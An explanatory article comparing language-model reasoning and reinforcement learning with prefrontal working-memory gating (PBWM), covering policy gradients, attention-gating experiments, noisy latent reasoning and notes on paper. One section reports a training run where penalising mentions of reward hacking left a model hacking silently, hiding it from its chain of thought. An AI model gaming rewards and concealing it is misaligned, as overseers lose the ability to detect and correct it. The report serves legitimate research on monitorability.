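$$\Delta\theta \ \propto\ \sum_{\text{responses}} A \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

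Here $x$ is the problem, $y_t$ is the token the model sampled at position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability it gave that token after the problem and the earlier tokens. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of change in the weights that makes the token more likely. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way.

Suppose a model answers the spider question with two tokens, an animal and a number. It samples "spider 8", which earns a reward of 1, and "insect 6", which earns 0. The advantages are +1 and −1.

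The model started with a 60% chance of writing "spider" and a 40% chance of writing "insect". Raising the log-probability of a sampled token raises that token's score by one minus its probability. Training on the good response therefore raises the score of "spider" by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and lowers that of "insect" by the same amount. Training on the bad response makes "insect" less likely, lowering its score by 0.6 and raising that of "spider" by the same amount. Averaged over the two responses, "spider" gains 0.5 and "insect" loses 0.5. The same calculation gives the changes at the second token.

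| | Before | After one update |
|---|---|---|
| "spider" as the first token | 60% | 80% |
| "8" after "spider" | 90% | 91% |
| "8" after "insect" | 20% | 23% |

(The example adjusts the scores directly, with a step size of 1. Real updates are much smaller.)

The reward depended only on the number, but the largest change was to the animal written before it. The advantage works much like dopamine's reward prediction error, with the average reward of the other responses as the expected reward. If both responses had been "spider 8", both advantages would have been zero and nothing would have changed. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a useless remark gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. PBWM's chemical tags have the same weakness. Butt and colleagues sample 32 responses to each problem, which helps because a remark equally common in good and bad responses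 gains little on average.

A real model computes token scores from its weights, through the residual stream and the keys and values at earlier positions, rather than having a separate adjustable score for each token in each context. To make "spider" more likely, the algorithm works backwards through that whole computation. It may strengthen the representation of "spider" at the question's last token, before the model has written anything. If the model answers immediately, the same update trains its silent reasoning. Reward therefore trains activations as well as text.

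However, the model samples only the tokens. With the same weights and the same text, a standard model computes the same activations every time, apart from rounding. Training can compare the rewards for a response that says "spider" and one that says "insect", but it can't compare the rewards for two different activations after the same text. The gradient shows how a small change in an activation would have affected the probability of the sampled tokens, but not what reward a different activation would have led to.

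### The sampled token as a gate

Written reasoning is therefore a strong candidate for the gating role. Sampling a token, like opening a gate in PBWM, is a discrete choice that reward makes more or less likely. The token then enters layer 1 at the next position, and attention can retrieve it at every later step. Researchers haven't found the mechanism that admits a concept to the J-space, so no comparable event is known for activations.

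But reward can train a choice that isn't a memory gate, as when a rat learns to press a lever. The task with one letter and one symbol involves a motor gate as well as memory gates, and reward can train all of them. Sampling resembles the motor gate at least as closely as it resembles a memory gate, since writing tokens is the only way a language model can act. A token becomes a memory only because the program feeds it back to the model.

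Text also fails the test of independence from output, and the model can't overwrite a written word in place the way PBWM overwrites the contents of a stripe.

A further difficulty is that PBWM separates the gate from the content, while a token combines them. When a model samples "42", it chooses the content and stores it in one step. It also can't choose to store nothing, because every pass adds a token. It can keep "42" out only by writing something else, and much of what it writes is wording such as "therefore", not intermediate results.

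Combining the two also makes learning harder. Suppose a model is right to write down a subtotal but gets the number wrong. The update makes that number less likely, but it may also make the model less likely to write down any subtotal at that point. A system with a separate gate could keep the habit of storing subtotals and correct only the arithmetic.

Text could use separate tokens for the gate and the content, such as "store" or "ignore" followed by a number. The model would then have to learn to treat the number differently depending on the word before it.

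### Attention heads that learned to gate

*Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory Tasks* (Soni, Traylor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a transformer can learn this. It revises the 2024 paper in which Traylor and colleagues compared keys to input gates and queries to output gates.

They turned the human task with two remembered items into text. Each trial has an instruction (store or ignore), one of two registers, and a symbol. The model has to predict whether the symbol is the same as the one currently stored in that register. On "store" trials, the new symbol then replaces the old one. For example:

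| Trial | Symbol in register 0 beforehand | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Store, register 0, symbol 4 | 3 | different |
| Ignore, register 0, symbol 7 | 4 | different |
| Ignore, register 0, symbol 4 | 4 | same |

The transformers had two layers with two attention heads each, and no MLPs. They were trained on 100,000 sequences of ten trials. Checking only whether a symbol was ever stored in the register gives the right answer 80% of the time, so a model has to do more than that to perform the task perfectly.

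In a model that had learned the task perfectly, the second layer directed 86.8% of its attention to trials marked "store" and 0.4% to trials marked "ignore". When the model made its prediction, 92.5% of its attention went to trials with the right register and 3.3% to those with the wrong one.

To find out what controlled this, Soni and colleagues used path patching, which copies one component's activations from a run with slightly different text into the original run. In one test, they changed a "store" to an "ignore" and copied only the keys from that trial. In the example, this would make the model treat symbol 4 as never stored on the first trial, so on the last trial its attention would go back to symbol 3 and it would answer "different". Attention shifted this way in every case they tested.

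In another test, they changed the register on the current trial and copied only the query. Attention moved to the symbol stored in the other register, and the answer changed to match. Changing the current symbol or instruction in the query had no such effect. The keys therefore determined which symbols later trials could retrieve, and the queries determined which one the model used.

This qualifies the objection that nothing keeps a token out of the key-value cache. The ignored symbol's key and value are still there, but later queries don't match the key, so for the purposes of the task the model has not stored the symbol. Replacement is still less like PBWM's, because the old key stays in the cache.

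#### When the gates appear

Attention doesn't automatically work as a gate. Soni and colleagues trained other models on easier versions of the task, in which each register had its own set of symbols, so each symbol identified its register. In one version, the ignored symbols also came from a separate set, so the model could learn to disregard them without learning what "ignore" means. The last column shows accuracy on combinations of symbol and register that were missing from training.

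| Training task | Input gate | Output gate | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full task, 5% of symbols held out | Learned | Learned | 99.7% |
| Full task, 60% of symbols held out | Learned | Learned | 95.3% |
| Separate symbols for each register | Learned | Not learned | 77.2% |
| Separate symbols for each register and for "ignore" | Not learned | Not learned | 88.6% |

The models learned only the gates that their task required. The models with neither gate did better on new combinations than those with only an input gate, but they scored only 80.8% on familiar combinations in the same test. They had probably memorised patterns that stopped working when anything changed.

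Adding a third register lowered accuracy to 95.4%, and doubling the training time made little difference. Storage couldn't have been the problem, because every earlier symbol was still in the text. Models that had first learned to manage two registers passed 95% within a few rounds of training on three, while training first on the easier version with separate symbols helped much less. Soni and colleagues conclude that learning to manage more items was the difficulty, which is also how Soni and Frank explain the limits of PBWM. The fall in performance as the number of items rose is better evidence of a working memory limit than the number of concepts in the J-space.

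#### From two layers to a large model

These results show that attention can learn to gate, but not that it does so in a large reasoning model. The text included a label for every register and explicit instructions about what to store. In an ordinary mathematics problem, a model has to identify which results matter and keep track of what each one refers to without that help.

High accuracy wouldn't show that a large model has learned gates, either. Of 20 small models trained from different random starting points, five answered every test question correctly and the other 15 scored between 94% and 99.99%. Many of those 15 failed the tests for gating, some scoring as low as 49%. A large model could likewise do well on working memory tasks by using a collection of shortcuts.

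Soni and colleagues also discuss the view that attention resembles the episodic memory of the hippocampus, in which similar past events can interfere with one another. Working memory needs only the current content of each register. They suggest that attention could support both kinds of memory, depending on the task. A large model trained on many tasks might then use some attention heads to search its whole past and others to track a few current items.

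The small models learned from the correct answers rather than from reward. Training adjusted their weights to make those answers more likely. With only two possible answers, a reward would provide nearly the same information, because if "same" is wrong, "different" must be right. But the attention heads changed gradually, following the gradient, whereas PBWM tries one gating action and then another. A closer test would train a model on the task by reward alone, then reverse which register leads to reward and use path patching to see whether the keys change.

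### Exploring with vectors

If reasoning stays in vectors, as in Coconut, there are no sampled words to compare. Butt and colleagues point out that the whole chain of vectors is then a fixed function of the prompt, so the usual policy-gradient methods have nothing in it to reinforce. In principle, an algorithm could calculate how each vector affected the answer by working backwards through every step, but this takes so much memory that it limited Coconut to six steps.

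Their solution was to add noise. Instead of sampling a token, the model blends the vectors for all possible tokens according to their probabilities, then adds a random vector:

$$\tilde{h}_t = p_{t-1}E + \sigma\varepsilon$$

Here $p_{t-1}$ contains the probabilities, $E$ contains the input vector for each token, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $\sigma$ sets its size. If the model gives "spider" a probability of 0.6 and "insect" 0.4, the next input is 60% of the "spider" vector plus 40% of the "insect" vector, plus noise. Butt and colleagues set the noise to about a third of the typical size of a token's vector.

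The noise makes each attempt different and gives each input a probability that the algorithm can raise or lower:

$$\log \pi(\tilde{h}_t) = -\frac{\lVert \tilde{h}_t - h_t \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

The vector $h_t$ is the blend before noise is added. The update moves the blend towards noisy inputs that lead to right answers and away from those that lead to wrong ones. Butt and colleagues could train chains of hundreds of vectors this way without showing the model any written solutions.

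The study compared three kinds of training in Llama and Qwen models. The first sampled ordinary tokens, the second used noisy blends of token vectors, and the third used the vector of the single most likely token plus noise, called a fuzzy token. The table shows GSM8K results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama trained on the same benchmark. All the models wrote ordinary tokens when tested.

| Training | Correct with one attempt | Correct at least once in 32 attempts |
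|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 96.8% |
| Ordinary tokens | 75.9% | 94.1% |
| Single tokens plus noise | 76.7% | 97.4% |
| Blends plus noise | 77.2% | 97.9% |

Training on ordinary tokens improved the model's most likely answer, but the model could no longer solve some problems in 32 attempts. The noisy methods avoided this loss. In a more extreme case, an 8-billion-parameter Llama was trained on GSM8K with ordinary tokens, and its score on harder problems from another benchmark fell from 44.4% to 20.2%. A model trained on blends scored 44.7%.

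Reward can therefore train a chain of vectors as well as a chain of tokens. But these results don't show that the models learned to use the vectors as a richer working memory. Single tokens with noise carry almost nothing beyond one word, yet they worked about as well as blends, so the noise may account for most of the benefit. All three kinds of model, including those trained on blends, also generally performed best when they wrote ordinary tokens at test time.

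Random noise is also an awkward substitute for choosing between options. Sampling can produce meaningful alternatives, such as "spider" and "insect". Noise moves a vector slightly in thousands of directions, most of which correspond to no particular idea. PBWM tries a few definite actions, so its exploration is closer to sampling tokens.

*SofT-GRPO* (2025) uses a different source of randomness, the Gumbel-Softmax method, which adds noise to each token's score before forming the blend. Picking the token with the highest noisy score would be the same as sampling a token, so the blend varies mainly among tokens to which the model gives a relatively high probability. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) uses blends mainly to enrich exploration during training and returns to ordinary tokens afterwards.

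Looped transformers also add unwritten reasoning, by running through their layers extra times. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) covers concerns that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, and reports that OpenAI's chief scientist says the company is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable. If the extra passes involve no random choices, they don't change what the model explores. Training would still compare different tokens by their reward, although the updates would also train the computation in the extra passes.

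### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

If the text holds the contents that guide a model's decisions, training the model to stop writing some of them should change the decisions that depend on them. Google came across a case of this in its own training.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what the developers intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run as small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes its figures:

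- Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training.
- Features of solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model had hacked 1,000 times at the start, 112 of them silently. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the features of the solutions did, there would be 1,260 at the end, 459 of them silent. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to 801.

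The policy gradient helps explain this. A successful hack still gets the task reward, but mentioning the hack is penalized. Responses that hack without saying so therefore have the highest advantage. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change in wording. The quoted passage doesn't give the number of hacks in that run, so it's unclear whether the penalty also caused the 26% rise.

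This is some of the most direct evidence that reward changes what enters the text, as the test for learned admission requires. But the model kept hacking without the words, so they were not necessary for the decision to hack. Text can apparently pass the test for learned admission even when its contents fail the test for causal use.

The decision may have depended on activations all along, or it may have come to depend on them during training. The model may also have started to describe its hacks in words that Google's count didn't include. A remark such as "I'll just make the tests pass", which comments on a plan, may be much easier to remove than a subtotal that the next step needs.

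A more informative experiment would penalise written subtotals but still reward correct answers, on arithmetic problems of different lengths. On short problems, the model could probably learn to keep the subtotals in its activations. On problems with more steps than its layers can complete, accuracy should fall unless the model finds a substitute, such as writing the subtotals in coded form. The Jacobian lens could show whether subtotals that disappear from the text become stronger in the J-space.

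Google gives the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. Other developers' models might respond differently. Cheng reports that Gemini models, even weaker ones, are better than OpenAI's at controlling the contents of their chains of thought, which may make it easier for them to drop particular words.

### Inner speech

Written reasoning might correspond to inner speech rather than to prefrontal working memory. In Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch's 1974 model, working memory has a central executive, which directs attention, and separate stores that serve it. One of these stores, the phonological loop, holds the sounds of words for about two seconds unless the person silently repeats them, as people do to remember a phone number.

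A chain of thought resembles this loop in that it is a sequence of words, the model produces it with the same machinery it uses to speak to others, and each word is fed back as input. When a person rehearses a number, the word they say to themselves is also both the act of storing and the content stored, so it is normal for this kind of memory to combine the two. Unlike silent inner speech, a chain of thought is output even if the user never sees it.

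The loop holds much less than a model's text, however. People can remember roughly as many words as they can say in two seconds, while a model can retrieve a number from thousands of tokens earlier. Human reasoning also depends less on the loop than a language model's reasoning depends on its text. Baddeley and Hitch asked people to judge whether sentences correctly described the order of two letters while repeating strings of digits. With as many as eight digits, people took about 50% longer, but their error rate stayed at around 5%. Filling a model's chain of thought with irrelevant text would impair its performance more on a long serial problem, because the model would have no way to return results to its early layers.

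Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argue for a stronger separation between language and thought in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024). They review brain scans in which language areas respond strongly to sentences but little to arithmetic, logic problems and other demanding tasks that don't involve language. They also cite people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their ability to produce and understand language but can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and reason about causes. Demanding tasks engage a different network, which includes parts of the prefrontal cortex.

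On this evidence, that some people think in words is a poor reason to equate written reasoning with prefrontal working memory. If written reasoning is like inner speech, it corresponds to a system that people can often reason without, and the activations are the better candidate for the prefrontal role.

But the argument from aphasia is about how human brains divide work. People with aphasia still have a prefrontal cortex with recurrent connections, which can use one result to produce the next without words. A standard transformer has to write a token to do this, so the evidence doesn't show that a language model could work without writing text.

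### Notes on paper

Text also resembles notes on paper, which last, can be exact, and can hold far more than anyone could keep in mind. A person doing long division on paper uses working memory to decide what to write, which digits to look at and what to do with them. On this comparison, the text is an external store, and working memory corresponds to whatever in the model makes those decisions.

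Recchia (2021), in *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration*, trained a small language model to use notes in almost exactly this way. The task was to find the remainder in long division. The notes were symbols on a grid of 99 by 99 squares, and the model learned from demonstrations made up of these actions:

- **Write** puts a symbol in a particular square and replaces any symbol already there.
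- **Look** reads the symbol in a particular square.
- **Clear** wipes the right-hand two-fifths of the grid so that the model can use it again as scratch paper.

After 200 demonstrations, the model got more than 80% of the problems right. An earlier transformer that learned from 2 million questions and answers that showed no steps got just under 40%.

The grid removes some of the problems with treating text as a working memory. The model can replace one symbol and leave the rest, much as PBWM can update one stripe. The text also separates the gate from the content, because "write" and a position specify where to store something, and the symbol specifies what to store. "Look" and a position work like an output gate. But the old symbols remain in the written list of actions, so the model could still attend to them after clearing the grid.

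The demonstrations also contained comments in curly brackets, which did not affect the grid. Recchia included them to make the steps easier to learn. For example, a comment might record that the second of two numbers is larger, just before the model writes a symbol that depends on the comparison. The same text could therefore contain both notes to look up later and an intermediate result for the next step. The intermediate result is closer to what people use working memory for.

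Recchia's model learned by imitation, so reward did not shape what it wrote or looked at. If a model learned to use the grid from reward alone, its "write" and "look" tokens would be rewarded gating actions on a store it could overwrite. That would be much closer to PBWM than an ordinary chain of thought is. The model's activations would still have to compute each symbol and select each square, and the grid would hold the results between steps.
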